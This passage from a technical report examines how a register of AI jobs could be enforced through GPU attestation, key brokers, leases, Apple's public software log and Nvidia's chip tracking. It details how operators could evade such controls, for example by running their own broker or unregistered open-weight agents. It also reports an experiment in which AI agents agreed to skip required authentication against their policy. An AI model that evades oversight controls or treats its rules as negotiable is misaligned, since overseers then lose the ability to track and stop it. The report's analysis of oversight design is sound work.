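| Blackwell | B200 and B300 servers | One, or up to eight with encrypted NVLink |
| Blackwell | RTX PRO 6000 | One |
| Vera Rubin | NVL72 rack | 72, with the rack's 36 processors |

Vera Rubin, the newest generation, treats a whole rack as one protected system. According to Nvidia's product page, the protection covers all 72 GPUs, the 36 Nvidia Vera processors and the connections among them. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* quotes Nvidia's claim that this is the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment". Protecting a whole rack makes attestation harder, and a June talk at the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, covered the challenge of attesting dozens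 of GPUs, processors and network switches as a single system.

Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Rubin racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud by November. This doesn't show that customers there can turn on confidential computing. When Nvidia announced the general availability of the racks on Oracle's cloud, it also announced that Oracle plans to offer a server with eight Rubin GPUs and two Intel processors, the closest successor to the server in the unregistered-agent example.

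Support also varies by supplier. In April 2026 Google Cloud was previewing both confidential virtual machines with the RTX PRO 6000 and Gemini models on Blackwell servers at customers' own sites, where the mode hides prompts from whoever runs the hardware (IT-Online's *Nvidia, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026)). Apple is also extending its Private Cloud Compute to Nvidia GPUs on Google Cloud. By May, Red Hat had tested OpenShift only with the H100 and the RTX PRO 6000, and it allowed one confidential GPU per pod, the unit in which OpenShift runs containers. A particular product may therefore still limit the mode to one GPU in 2026, even though Nvidia's hardware and drivers can do more.

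Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* also requires AMD's Milan or Genoa processors or Intel's Emerald Rapids or Granite Rapids for its container setup, so an H100 in a server with an older processor can't use the mode. All of a server's GPUs must be in the mode, so an operator can't set aside two of eight for registered work and leave the rest as they were. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* excludes GPUs that an operator has divided among several users. Google Cloud rents out pieces as small as an eighth of a GPU, but an agent of that size would need a whole GPU under Nvidia's container setup.

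Any such list goes out of date quickly. Nvidia's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns readers to treat its support details as a snapshot. A register that required the mode would need a current list of the server, processor, GPU and driver combinations that can comply, and a policy for owners whose combination no longer qualifies or does not yet qualify.

### The cost in speed

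Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance with confidential computing on, and its July 2026 post describes the test behind that figure. Engineers ran Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, on a server of B300 GPUs, inside a virtual machine on an Intel processor with TDX. They used SGLang, a program for serving language models, and compared results with confidential computing on and off. They tested 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, with prompts of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and answers of 1,024 tokens.

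Tokens produced per second fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, with an average loss of about 3.9%. Only two of the 14 combinations lost 2% or less, so the 98% figure is close to the best case, though a 4% loss is still small. Shorter prompts generally did worse, with the largest loss at 128 simultaneous requests.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models in confidential virtual machines, found a much wider range on Blackwell GPUs with Intel TDX. The delay between tokens grew by about 1% with serving software adapted to confidential computing, and by about 30% with unadapted software when the GPU's arithmetic was the bottleneck. When the server handled few requests at once, the delay more than doubled in the worst case. Training throughput changed by 18% to 32%, which Tinfoil counts as overhead from confidential computing.

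These results don't really conflict. Nvidia explains that the processor must protect each batch of work it sends to the GPU, which adds a small delay, so software that sends many small batches is delayed more often. Data also moves more slowly between the processor and GPU, because the sender must encrypt it into a shared area of memory and the receiver must decrypt it. Nvidia's test included changes to SGLang, and to a library SGLang uses, that were made to reduce these delays. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, newer hardware can remove the shared area if the processor and GPU both support a direct encrypted connection.

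A compulsory register based on the ready state would impose the performance loss on everyone, whereas a company that chooses the mode to protect its data can decide whether the loss is worth it. For serving a model with well-tuned software, the loss would probably be a few per cent, which most operators could absorb. But on Tinfoil's figures, a developer training on 1,000 GPUs would lose the equivalent of 180 to 320 of them.

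## Releasing model keys only to registered containers

A company that owns a valuable AI model may want to run it on a customer's servers without letting the customer's administrators copy it. It can deliver the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. Nvidia publishes a reference architecture (a recommended combination of parts and settings) for this. It is the closest existing system to a rule that jobs must be registered before they run, because the key is released only if someone has approved the job's software in advance. However, jobs that don't need the key can run without this approval.

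### Confidential containers and the key broker

Many companies run their containers on Kubernetes, an open-source system that groups them into pods and assigns them to servers. Pods on an ordinary server share its operating system, so the server's administrator can read their memory. Confidential Containers, another open-source project, starts each pod inside its own small confidential virtual machine, and Nvidia's architecture adds GPUs in confidential-computing mode. The virtual machine starts from a guest image, which contains its operating system and is separate from the container image that holds the AI software.

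A program called Trustee decides who gets a key. Nvidia's *Attestation* divides it into three services and the policy they apply:

- The key broker receives requests for keys and other secrets, and releases them if the policy allows. It is the relying party in the IETF's terms.
- The attestation service is the verifier, which checks the hardware's evidence.
- The reference-value store holds the approved measurements.
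- The policy contains the rules for releasing each secret. By default, a machine that has not presented valid evidence from a TEE gets nothing.

Nvidia's configuration template requires operators to register the guest image's SHA-256 hash in the store before the broker releases any production key. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* extends registration to the container image, the virtual machine's security settings, the GPUs' state and the target environment. An organisation could build a workload register around this store, but it would have to record each job's owner and limits elsewhere. The store could support expiry dates, because Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* counts an expired reference value as a failed verification.

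Whoever can add values to the store decides what counts as registered. According to Confidential Containers' *Reference Values*, one tool can add them without the key broker's administrator credentials, so a registrar could approve software without access to the keys. In Nvidia's flow, the values come from the supplier of the confidential-computing software and from the platform operator, who runs the servers. But the platform operator is also one of the parties the architecture hides the model from. The model's owner stays in control by holding the keys and writing the policy for releasing them.

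A register would need the same separation, since an operator who runs both the store and the broker can approve their own jobs. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* describes a permissive broker profile for development and testing, while Red Hat's restricted profile generates strict policies. The register's staff would also have to know which profile an operator's broker uses.

### One job from registration to start

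Suppose a hospital licenses a proprietary model and runs it on its own eight-GPU server. Nvidia's flow and Red Hat's account of the same key broker together give these steps:

1. The model's owner builds and signs a container image with the serving software, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy for releasing the key.
2. The registrar adds the approved hashes to the reference-value store and records the job's owner and expiry date in the register.
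3. The hospital's administrator asks Kubernetes to start the pod. The request includes a settings file, called init-data, that can list the permitted container images.
4. Kubernetes picks a suitable server, which starts the confidential virtual machine. The processor measures the guest image, and the hash of the init-data also goes into its evidence.
5. Software inside the virtual machine asks the key broker for the model's key. The broker returns a nonce and a session identifier.
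6. An attestation agent, a small program in the guest, collects the reports from the processor and the GPUs and sends them to the broker. In Nvidia's *Early Access* documentation, this agent also sets the GPUs to the ready state.
7. Once the attestation service has results for both reports, it issues a token that grades the processor and the GPU separately on up to eight aspects, such as hardware, configuration and executables. Grades from 2 to 31 count as a pass.
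8. The broker applies the release policy to the token and sends the key into the virtual machine over an encrypted channel.
9. The guest software decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the model starts answering requests.

The policy may leave some aspects ungraded. In Red Hat's sample token, five of the eight grades, including the one for the file system, are 0 for both the processor and the GPU, and both still pass overall. A registrar who cares about a particular aspect therefore has to check that the policy grades it.

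When a job uses more than one GPU, Nvidia requires all of the server's GPUs to go to a single confidential virtual machine. On an eight-GPU server, this simplifies the register, because a large job takes the whole machine and needs only one entry.

### Three jobs on the same server

In the first test, the hospital's administrator builds a new serving image and starts it without registering it. The virtual machine boots, but the image doesn't match any approved value, so the broker denies the request and the weights stay encrypted. Nvidia includes this case in its acceptance tests and expects the same result if someone alters the pod's launch settings, turns off the GPUs' confidential mode or lets the certificates expire. The denial log records the failed measurement, which helps the register's staff find out who tried to run what.

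The second job is the unregistered agent from the earlier cases, with a public image and open weights that the operator downloaded. It runs because it needs none of the features that Nvidia lists as requiring attestation. Those features all involve secrets: encrypted container images, private image stores, sealed passwords and direct requests for keys.

Nvidia's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata*, the guide to an older preview, gives instructions for starting a small GPU program in a confidential container without a key broker or any register of containers. Software in the guest first checks the GPU. If the check fails, the container still starts, but its GPU software stops with an error. On a genuine GPU, the check passes whatever program the container runs.

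The operator could also avoid confidential containers altogether. Nvidia lets a cluster mix confidential and ordinary servers, and an administrator can turn off a server's confidential mode by changing a label. The operator could instead use a different key broker. A draft of Nvidia's documentation puts the broker's address in the pod's own settings, and Trustee is free software that starts on a Linux machine with a few commands, so the operator could run their own copy and approve their own image. That copy wouldn't have the hospital's model key, but the agent doesn't need one.

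Confidential Containers can also check an image before running it. Confidential DevHub's *Attestation* gives an example in which the init-data configures the guest to attest, fetch a policy and verify that the image is allowed before the container starts. This is very close to a register that blocks unlisted jobs, but whoever starts the pod supplies the init-data, and an operator with administrator rights can leave out the check. The broker would then withhold its secrets because the hash of the init-data had changed, but the GPUs would still work.

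The broker's power therefore depends on how much the operator needs from it. *C8s* (2026), which describes a confidential version of Kubernetes, lists model weights, encrypted datasets, signing keys for other services and proprietary code as things a broker can hold. The more of these a hospital keeps in the broker, the less an unregistered agent can do with the hospital's own systems, but the agent would still have the public internet and eight GPUs. Withholding the keys might be enough protection against a careless employee, but not against someone who wants the agent to attack other people's systems.

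In the third test, the operator uses the registered image but gives the model an unregistered task, such as emailing every company on a list. This also runs, because the broker released the key when the server started, before anyone gave the model its task. The harness that connects the model to email may be running on a laptop, outside the attested machine.

Nvidia's template accepts requests only from an approved gateway, and according to its *Conclusion*, the customer controls the approved inputs and outputs. The gateway could require a task number from the register with every request. That would catch someone who forgot to register, but the gateway would have trouble telling whether the text of a request matched the task registered under that number. Still, the register would be more useful here than for the open-weight agent, because it would show which server holds the model and who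 is responsible for it. People trying to stop the agent could then at least cut off the model it depends on.

### What an entry can identify

*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises Confidential Containers for measuring the guest operating system but not the container image. A verifier learns that a trusted version of Linux is running, but not which program it runs. According to the paper, measuring container images at start-up would be too slow because they can be large.

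*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service built on the same project whose attestation does cover the container. Its init-data, which is included in the evidence, lists the container image hashes, the start-up commands and the storage the containers may use. The two accounts are compatible because the container becomes part of the evidence if whoever sets up the service lists it in the init-data. The listing affects key release only if the release policy requires that init-data, so a registrar who approves only the guest image in effect approves every container that guest will run.

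The same service also restricts each registered container image to one model. The image includes the expected hashes of the weights and other model files, and a start-up program checks the downloaded files against them before the serving software loads anything. The drawback is that every new version of the weights, including a small fine-tune, needs a new image and a new registration.

*C8s* ties each key to a particular combination of measurement and image hash. In one of its two modes, the broker forwards each approved request to a service run by the customer, which holds the key and can still refuse to release it. That service could look up the job's owner and expiry date in a register before every release.

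According to a talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, a pod's containers can also start, stop or change while it is running, which makes it hard to guarantee that the evidence still describes the pod. An append-only measurement register doesn't suit such changes because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a verifier would need the full history of every pod that had ever run on the machine to interpret the final value.

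The dstack-capsule system lets several pods share one confidential virtual machine. It measures the system software once and then freezes the measurement register. For each pod, a program on the machine hashes the full specification, including the images, commands and resource limits, and puts the result in a field that the processor signs with every report. The specification also lists the network addresses the pod may contact, so a verifier can check that limit as well. This list would be useful in an AI agent's registration, because other software can enforce a limit such as "may reach only these two services" whatever the model decides to do.

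Sharing one virtual machine among pods saves memory. Yang and colleagues estimate that Confidential Containers needs about 2 GB per pod, which limits a 64 GB server to about 30 pods. But sharing requires more trust in software. The processor signs whatever hash the program gives it, so the verifier has to rely on that program, and a pod that broke out of its container would be inside the same virtual machine as the others.

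### Attesting what an agent may do

Kurtz and Krawiecka review several proposals that go further and attest an agent's authority. Huang and colleagues suggest recording an agent's permitted tools, data and behavioural limits in signed credentials that other systems can check. A related proposal is a directory that would return an agent's verified permissions along with its address. These would make good register entries, but a credential only records permission, so another system has to block the agent when it exceeds that permission.

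The agent should not do the checking. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which AI agents were instructed to authenticate each other. In one run, two agents agreed to skip authentication in one direction, against their policy. The researchers attributed this to the language models treating the policy as negotiable. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that ordinary software outside the model has to enforce these rules.

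Kurtz and Krawiecka also propose an idea they call speculative. If an agent's tools are fixed when it starts, the first measurement could include them, so a single report would show both the agent's software and every tool it can use. This would fit a register well, since adding a tool would change the agent's hash. But they point out that harmless tools can be dangerous together. An agent that can read files and send email can leak the files, even if the registrar approved each tool separately.

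Even a complete list of tools would not determine what the agent does with them. Attesting the code of a program with a fixed sequence of steps tells you a lot about its behaviour, but an AI agent chooses its steps while it is running, so two agents with identical measurements may behave very differently. Kurtz and Krawiecka propose a separate model that compares each risky request with the registered task description and blocks or escalates those that don't fit. As of March 2026, they described this as a research agenda, not a finished product. It would at least check the third test job at the right moment, when the agent acts.

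### Deleting an entry while the job is running

If the register's staff delete the entry for the hospital's model to stop it, the job keeps running, because it already has its key and the serving software has no reason to contact the broker again. The deletion takes effect the next time the job starts, which might be months later. Similarly, in Nvidia's acceptance tests, decryption is expected to fail "during boot or startup" after a model's owner disables a key.

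The staff could use the register and the broker's log to identify the server, then ask the hospital to shut down the virtual machine, which would take effect immediately. Confidential computing does not prevent this, since it hides the machine's contents from the host but doesn't guarantee that the host will keep it running. This is harder when the hospital's administrators are asleep, unreachable or unwilling.

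A lease, meaning a permission that expires unless the job renews it, would cover that case. Each renewal would require a fresh attestation and a current register entry. The guest image would include a small timer program that erases the key and shuts down the virtual machine when the lease ends. The host can't alter this program from outside, and an operator who removes it from the image changes the image's hash and so never gets the key. The timer also needs a clock that the host can't slow down.

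Existing systems do part of this. Yang and colleagues give each pod a signed proof with an issue time and an expiry time, and their key service checks the signature before returning the pod's keys. The expiry time can stop a pod from using an old proof to get more keys, but it does not remove the keys the pod already has.

The delay depends on four quantities. Let *L* be the length of the lease, *R* the time between renewals, *c* the time it takes a deletion to reach the broker, and *s* the time the job needs to shut down. In the worst case, the job renews just before the deletion reaches the broker. If it can contact the broker at the next renewal and stops when the broker refuses, then:

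longest delay = *c* + *R* + *s*

If the job can't reach the broker, perhaps because the operator has cut the connection on purpose, it continues until the lease runs out:

longest delay = *c* + *L* + *s*

A broker outage also affects jobs that are still registered. A job that was about to renew has already used *R* of its lease, so every job can keep running through an outage of *L* − *R*, but some will stop soon after that. The table uses illustrative values of two minutes for *c*, one minute for *s* and 10,000 servers in the register.

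| Lease (*L*) | Renewal every (*R*) | Longest delay, broker reachable | Longest delay, broker unreachable | Outage that every job survives | Renewals per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 8 hours | 8 h 3 min | 24 h 3 min | 16 hours | 30,000 |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 23 min | 1 h 3 min | 40 minutes | 720,000 |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 8 min | 18 min | 10 minutes | 2,880,000 |

The one-hour lease seems a reasonable compromise for most jobs, because a 24-hour lease is little help in an emergency and a 15-minute lease would let a short fault at the broker stop every registered job. With eight GPUs per server, a 15-minute lease would also generate about 23 million GPU reports a day, or 267 per second, if every renewal included all of them. Nvidia's service would probably have to handle most of these, and Intel warns that customers who send it requests without an access key may face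 limits and interruptions. Since the GPU's firmware can't change until the next reset, most renewals could probably leave out the GPU reports and check only the processor and the register.

Short-lived credentials work the same way, except that another computer enforces the time limit. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend giving agents access for one task at a time and withdrawing it when the task ends. If the hospital's database accepts a password for only 15 minutes, an agent that is no longer registered loses access within that time, even if its own timer fails. The model would keep running, but with less to work on. None of these leases affects the operator with open weights, who has no key or password to renew. Stopping that job would take a limit inside the chip.

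### When the key broker is down

Nvidia's design fails closed, so during a broker outage new registered jobs can't start and running jobs that crash can't restart. Without leases, the other running jobs continue. With one-hour leases, every registered job would stop within about an hour of the broker's failure, and all of them would request keys again when it recovered.

The operator can reduce the risk by running several copies of the broker in different places. Nvidia's first general release leaves this and the choice of an external key store to the operator. Its template also allows a local cache for the certificate and revocation data that attestation needs, which helps during short interruptions at Nvidia's end. If an interruption lasts until the cached data expires, attestation fails and the broker releases no key.

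The staff might also want an emergency procedure that extends every lease for a few hours. The timers could accept an extension signed with a key that is kept offline and requires two people to use. This would keep hospital jobs running during an outage, but it would also extend the lease of any job the staff had just tried to stop. The extension would need to exclude deleted entries, and the staff would have to keep a list of them somewhere that doesn't depend on the broker.

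A broker outage harms only registered operators. An unregistered agent with open weights would keep running because it never contacts the broker. Frequent outages would give some operators a reason to switch from protected models to open ones, and the register would then cover fewer of the jobs it was meant to track.

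## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and its public log of software

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac, such as summarising a long email. The device sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log, so the log works like a workload register that anybody can read. This keeps customers' data from unapproved servers, much as a key broker keeps a model owner's secret from unapproved software.

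### How a phone chooses a server

PCC has to decrypt a request in order to answer it, so encryption alone can't hide the contents from whoever runs the servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the June 2024 post that announced the service, describes how the phone picks a server it can rely on:

1. The phone asks for a server. A load balancer, which spreads requests over the fleet, returns a small set of servers that are probably free. The phone's message contains nothing that identifies the user, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.
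2. The phone checks each server's certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware, and its attestation, which contains measurements of all the code on the server.
3. The phone compares the measurements with the log and drops any server that doesn't match a listed release.
4. The phone encrypts the request with a new key, then encrypts that key to the public keys of the remaining servers only.
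5. One of those servers decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data.

A server running unlisted software therefore receives either no data or data it can't read. It can't get the approved servers' private keys, because those keys never leave the Secure Enclave, a security processor inside Apple's chips.

Apple also limits how far a PCC server's software can differ from its attestation. The servers have no remote shell or debugging tools for administrators. They run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server, and nobody can add more until the next restart. The start-up measurements therefore still cover all the server's code hours later.

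The log covers only software, so Apple checks the hardware separately. It photographs each server's components at high resolution during manufacture, seals the case with a tamper switch and inspects the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) includes the accounting firm Ernst & Young's examination of Apple's claims about its provisioning system for the year to April 2026.

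### A log with four entries

If Apple published its list of releases on an ordinary web page, it could change an old entry without anyone noticing. An append-only log makes such changes detectable by hashing all the entries together. The IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025) describes a common structure, a tree in which every parent is the hash of its two children combined. Suppose that Apple has released four versions of its server software, with measurements *m1* to *m4*. In simplified form, the tree is:

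*h12* = H(*m1* ‖ *m2*)

*h34* = H(*m3* ‖ *m4*)

*top4* = H(*h12* ‖ *h34*)

The log's operator signs the 32-byte top hash. To prove that release 3 is in the log, the operator sends the phone *m4* and *h12*. The phone already has *m3* from the server's attestation. It hashes *m3* with *m4* to get *h34*, hashes *h12* with *h34*, and compares the result with the signed top hash. This inclusion proof contains two hashes for a log of four releases and 20 hashes (640 bytes) for a log of a million, so the phone doesn't have to download the whole log.

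When Apple adds a fifth release, the new top hash is:

*top5* = H(*top4* ‖ *m5*)

Anyone who kept *top4* can repeat this calculation, called a consistency proof, to confirm that the new log contains the old one unchanged. If Apple had since deleted or replaced release 2, *h12* would have changed and the new top hash would no longer match.

These proofs don't rule out an operator keeping two separate logs, each internally consistent, and showing one to researchers and the other to the phones it wants to deceive. To catch this, phones and researchers have to compare the top hashes they receive.

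Someone also has to read the log and act on what they find. Web browsers rely on similar logs to catch falsely issued website certificates. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone can monitor those logs, but whoever finds a bad certificate has to use existing channels, such as asking the issuer to revoke it.

### What an outsider can check

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, describes tools that run on any Mac with an Apple processor and at least 16 GB of memory. The tools let a researcher list the releases, verify the log's consistency, download the binaries (the compiled programs) for each release and start a release in a virtual machine. The researcher can send requests to the virtual machine, where a demonstration model answers them, and modify the software to see how it behaves. Apple also published the source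 code of some components, including the program on the phone that checks attestations. It offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code.

Apple promises to publish the binaries for each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. Until then, phones may send personal data to software that outside researchers cannot download.

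The binaries are also hard to compare with the source code. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that researchers can't compile Apple's source code into an identical binary, and that the binaries lack symbols, the names that make machine code easier to follow. They also found that the servers behaved differently from the published code. Each device holds a long-lived token showing that it may use PCC. The published code checks the signature on this token, but PCC still answered the researchers' request after they overwrote the signature with zeros. This flaw concerns who may use the service and does not expose users' data, but it shows that reading the source code isn't enough to know how the servers behave.

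A harder problem is that software can do its stated job and secretly do something else as well. In September 2026 Apple introduced a camera mode in which PCC turns signed data from the camera's sensor into an authenticated photo. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small imitation of that service, with its own log, and ran two photo-processing programs on it. The programs returned identical images for all 27 test photos, but one also secretly saved about 48 KB of training data per photo, from which the researchers could reconstruct a 64 × 64-pixel version almost perfectly.

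The phone's stand-in accepted both programs because both were in the log, and it rejected the second once the researchers removed it from the log. The refusal therefore worked, but it depended entirely on which programs somebody had listed. Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple keeps anything from users' photos. Like any reference value, a listing is reliable only to the extent that someone has inspected the program.

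### Who writes, who reads and who refuses

Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide for people who build such logs, distinguishes between logs that anyone can read and logs to which anyone can submit entries. Anyone can read Apple's log, but only Apple decides which releases to add. Apple can therefore approve its own software, like an operator who runs their own key broker. It could still approve a release that spies on users, but the release would stay on the public record permanently, and Apple would eventually have to publish the binary. This is probably a strong deterrent for a company that markets its products as private.

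The phone refuses to send data to a server running unlisted software, which has two advantages over relying on a key broker. The phone checks each new request, so a server that switched to unlisted software would stop receiving data almost immediately, whereas a job that already has its key can run for months. The phone's owner also has no reason to remove the check, because it protects their own data, whereas an operator with an unregistered job would gain from removing the check that blocks it. Owners can alter the software on their devices, as Dittmar and colleagues did when they turned off a Mac's security features to send PCC their own prompts, but anyone who removed the log check would put only their own requests at risk.

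Apple's log records measurements of code, but not the job owner, task or limits that a workload register needs. It also doesn't show which servers run a given release. This doesn't matter much for PCC, where Apple controls all the software and can find its own servers, but a register covering many companies would have to record locations separately.

Withdrawing permission is also awkward, because nobody can remove an entry from an append-only log without detection. A register could put an expiry date in each entry and cancel an entry by adding a second one. The phones, or whatever else did the checking, would then have to look for cancellations as well as listings.

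A public register could also reveal too much. Google's guide gives the example of a log that lists software packages before their public release, and AI companies would have the same worry about unreleased models. The register could publish only hashes, and inspectors could receive the software itself. Outsiders could then confirm that nobody had rewritten the register, but they would have to trust the inspectors about what the software does.

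### Agents arrive on PCC

ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' published policies, dates a revision of Apple's PCC security guide to 7 July 2026 (*Change record*, 2026). The new table of contents, as captured by ConductAtlas, includes a "PCC Agent" that coordinates the use of tools across several servers and a "Multi-Turn Agent" for longer conversations, which keeps a limited amount of information from one request to the next.

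An agent's work may pass through servers that the phone never checked itself. For this case, the guide describes "transitive trust", in which PCC servers validate each other's attestations for the phone. A workload register would need something similar for agents that hand work to other agents. Otherwise, an unregistered agent could get its work done through a registered one.

The guide also covers settings that Apple can change while a server is running. The log can show which agent software Apple has released, but a setting could change how that software behaves without changing its code.

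### Apple's software on rented GPUs

PCC began under unusually favourable conditions. Apple designed the chip, the operating system and the phone, so without needing another company's agreement it could make the servers run only signed code and make the phones refuse to use servers running anything else. Apple also wrote all the software on the servers, so the list of software to log was fairly short. A general cloud provider has thousands of customers, who run whatever software they like and may change it several times a day.

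Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, announced that PCC would no longer run only on Apple's own chips. It would also run on Google Cloud, using Nvidia GPUs with confidential computing, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still approves all PCC software, and its devices trust only the PCC software it has approved.

To make up for its loss of control over the hardware, Apple added several safeguards. It keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. For components that could leak user data if an attacker took them over, attestation depends on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor isn't enough to forge an attestation. Apple also applies its transparency rules to the host's firmware and operating system, whereas an ordinary confidential virtual machine treats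 the host as untrusted. In June, Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during the summer preview.

The log can therefore work on rented GPUs if one company controls both the software and the client. A cloud provider would find it much harder to impose such a log on customers who write their own software and have their own clients, because the provider doesn't control the devices that could refuse to send data to servers running unlogged software.

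Other private AI services have copied parts of this design. Tinfoil, which uses Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware, records measurements of its code on Sigstore, a public log for software, and its client compares the server's attestation with known values. In Meta's Private Processing, the client also checks measurements against a "third-party ledger", according to Meta's description as quoted by sysdesign-wiki, a website on system design. With an outside ledger, the company would need someone else's help to show different logs to different people.

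Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips for users of mobile devices, relied more on auditors at first. Google said an external auditor had validated the design of the initial release, and it put further transparency and attestation on its roadmap. The security company NCC Group (2025) began reviewing the system for Google in spring 2025, spending 21 person-days on its architecture and 20 on the cryptography that protects its connections. An audit covers the system as it was at the time, while Apple's log gains an entry with every release, though NCC Group's experts may well have found problems that a volunteer with a Mac would miss.

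### The unregistered agent and the phones

The operator starts the agent on their own eight-GPU server, and the log has no effect on the agent. No iPhone would send a request to this server, because it has no certificate from Apple and its software isn't in the log, but the agent doesn't need those requests to run. It would also run on GPUs rented from Google Cloud outside the PCC fleet.

The signature check on Apple's own PCC servers would stop the agent from starting, whether or not it was in the log, because Apple hadn't signed its code. In its 2024 post, Apple requires software to be in the log before it can receive users' data, but doesn't mention the log as a requirement for starting software. If Apple signed a release but left it out of the log, a server could presumably still run it, but no phone would send it any data. A listed release can receive requests from any Apple device that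 uses the service, and the log doesn't limit what users ask it to do.

More agents could be affected if businesses also refused requests from unattested software. Banks, email providers and online shops, for example, could accept requests only from AI agents that proved through attestation that they were running registered software. An unregistered agent would still run on its operator's GPUs, but it could do less with outside services. Businesses that required attestation would have to turn away customers whose agents couldn't provide it, and those customers would go to shops that didn't require it.

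## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the tracking of installed GPUs

Apple can find the servers in its private cloud because it runs them and keeps a record of the hardware, but Nvidia sells its GPUs to other companies, which may move, rent out or resell them. Fleet Intelligence is a free Nvidia service that shows owners of data-centre GPUs which chips they have, how well the chips are working and, for newer models, whether the firmware is genuine. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use it, to help catch smuggled chips. A workload register would need a similar list, because people trying to stop a job have to know which machines exist before they can find out what each one is running.

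### What the service collects

The customer installs a small monitoring program on each GPU server (Nvidia calls it an agent, but it isn't an AI agent). According to Nvidia's post on the general release, the program sends readings to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer sees the whole fleet on a dashboard, divided into zones for each site. It monitors the GPUs' power, temperature, memory, errors and utilisation (how busy they are), and the server's disks, network, drivers and containers (Nvidia, 2026). The source code is public, so customers can check what leaves their servers. The program only reads data and can't change the server's settings.

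The service also checks the GPUs' firmware. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the monitoring program sends each GPU's signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail.

The check does not require confidential-computing (CC) mode. Nvidia's *DEB Installation*, a guide to installing the program on Ubuntu, states that attestation for this service "applies to non-CC mode systems". The check therefore avoids the mode's hardware requirements and loss of speed, but no TEE in the processor measures the software that runs on the server.

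Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and newer GPUs. It monitors Hopper GPUs such as the H100 but doesn't attest them, even though an H100 can sign an attestation report in confidential-computing mode. This gap matters for smuggling because vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling H100s, according to a New York Times report cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025).

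Nvidia describes signatures only for the firmware measurements. The readings for utilisation, power and containers come from an open-source program that the server's administrator controls. The administrator could alter the program to send false readings, or remove it with one command given in Nvidia's installation guide. For a Hopper server, the service relies on the administrator's honesty for every reading.

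### From an optional tool to a requirement

When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it stressed that installation was optional and said its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. This addressed an existing concern, as Chinese authorities had already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after US lawmakers proposed tracking them. According to Infobae, Nvidia told Reuters that the service could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

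Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. On 30 November it said it would require the tool for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. The tool would let these providers verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Its statement mentions no exceptions, although CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement covers "some" overseas providers.

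Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a small share of all installed GPUs, since Nvidia's DGX Cloud alone runs hundreds of thousands.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has given neither a start date nor its method for checking location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has announced no enforcement procedure or penalty.

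The most obvious penalty would be to refuse further sales. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US supplier with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that new US export rules would slow down honest customers, but said his company would promise to install the tool if that helped get their orders approved. This kind of pressure works on a provider that wants to buy more chips, but does little against the shell companies that Transformer describes, which import GPUs legally, relabel them, ship them to China and then disappear.

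### Working out where a chip is from signal delay

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence judges location from server readings and communications delay. Nvidia's post on the general release doesn't mention delay, so it is uncertain how much the service relies on it. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explained to Transformer how the delay method works. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a challenge to the chip, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive.

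No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal had at most *t*/2 milliseconds to travel each way, so:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × *t* / 2 = 150 km × *t*

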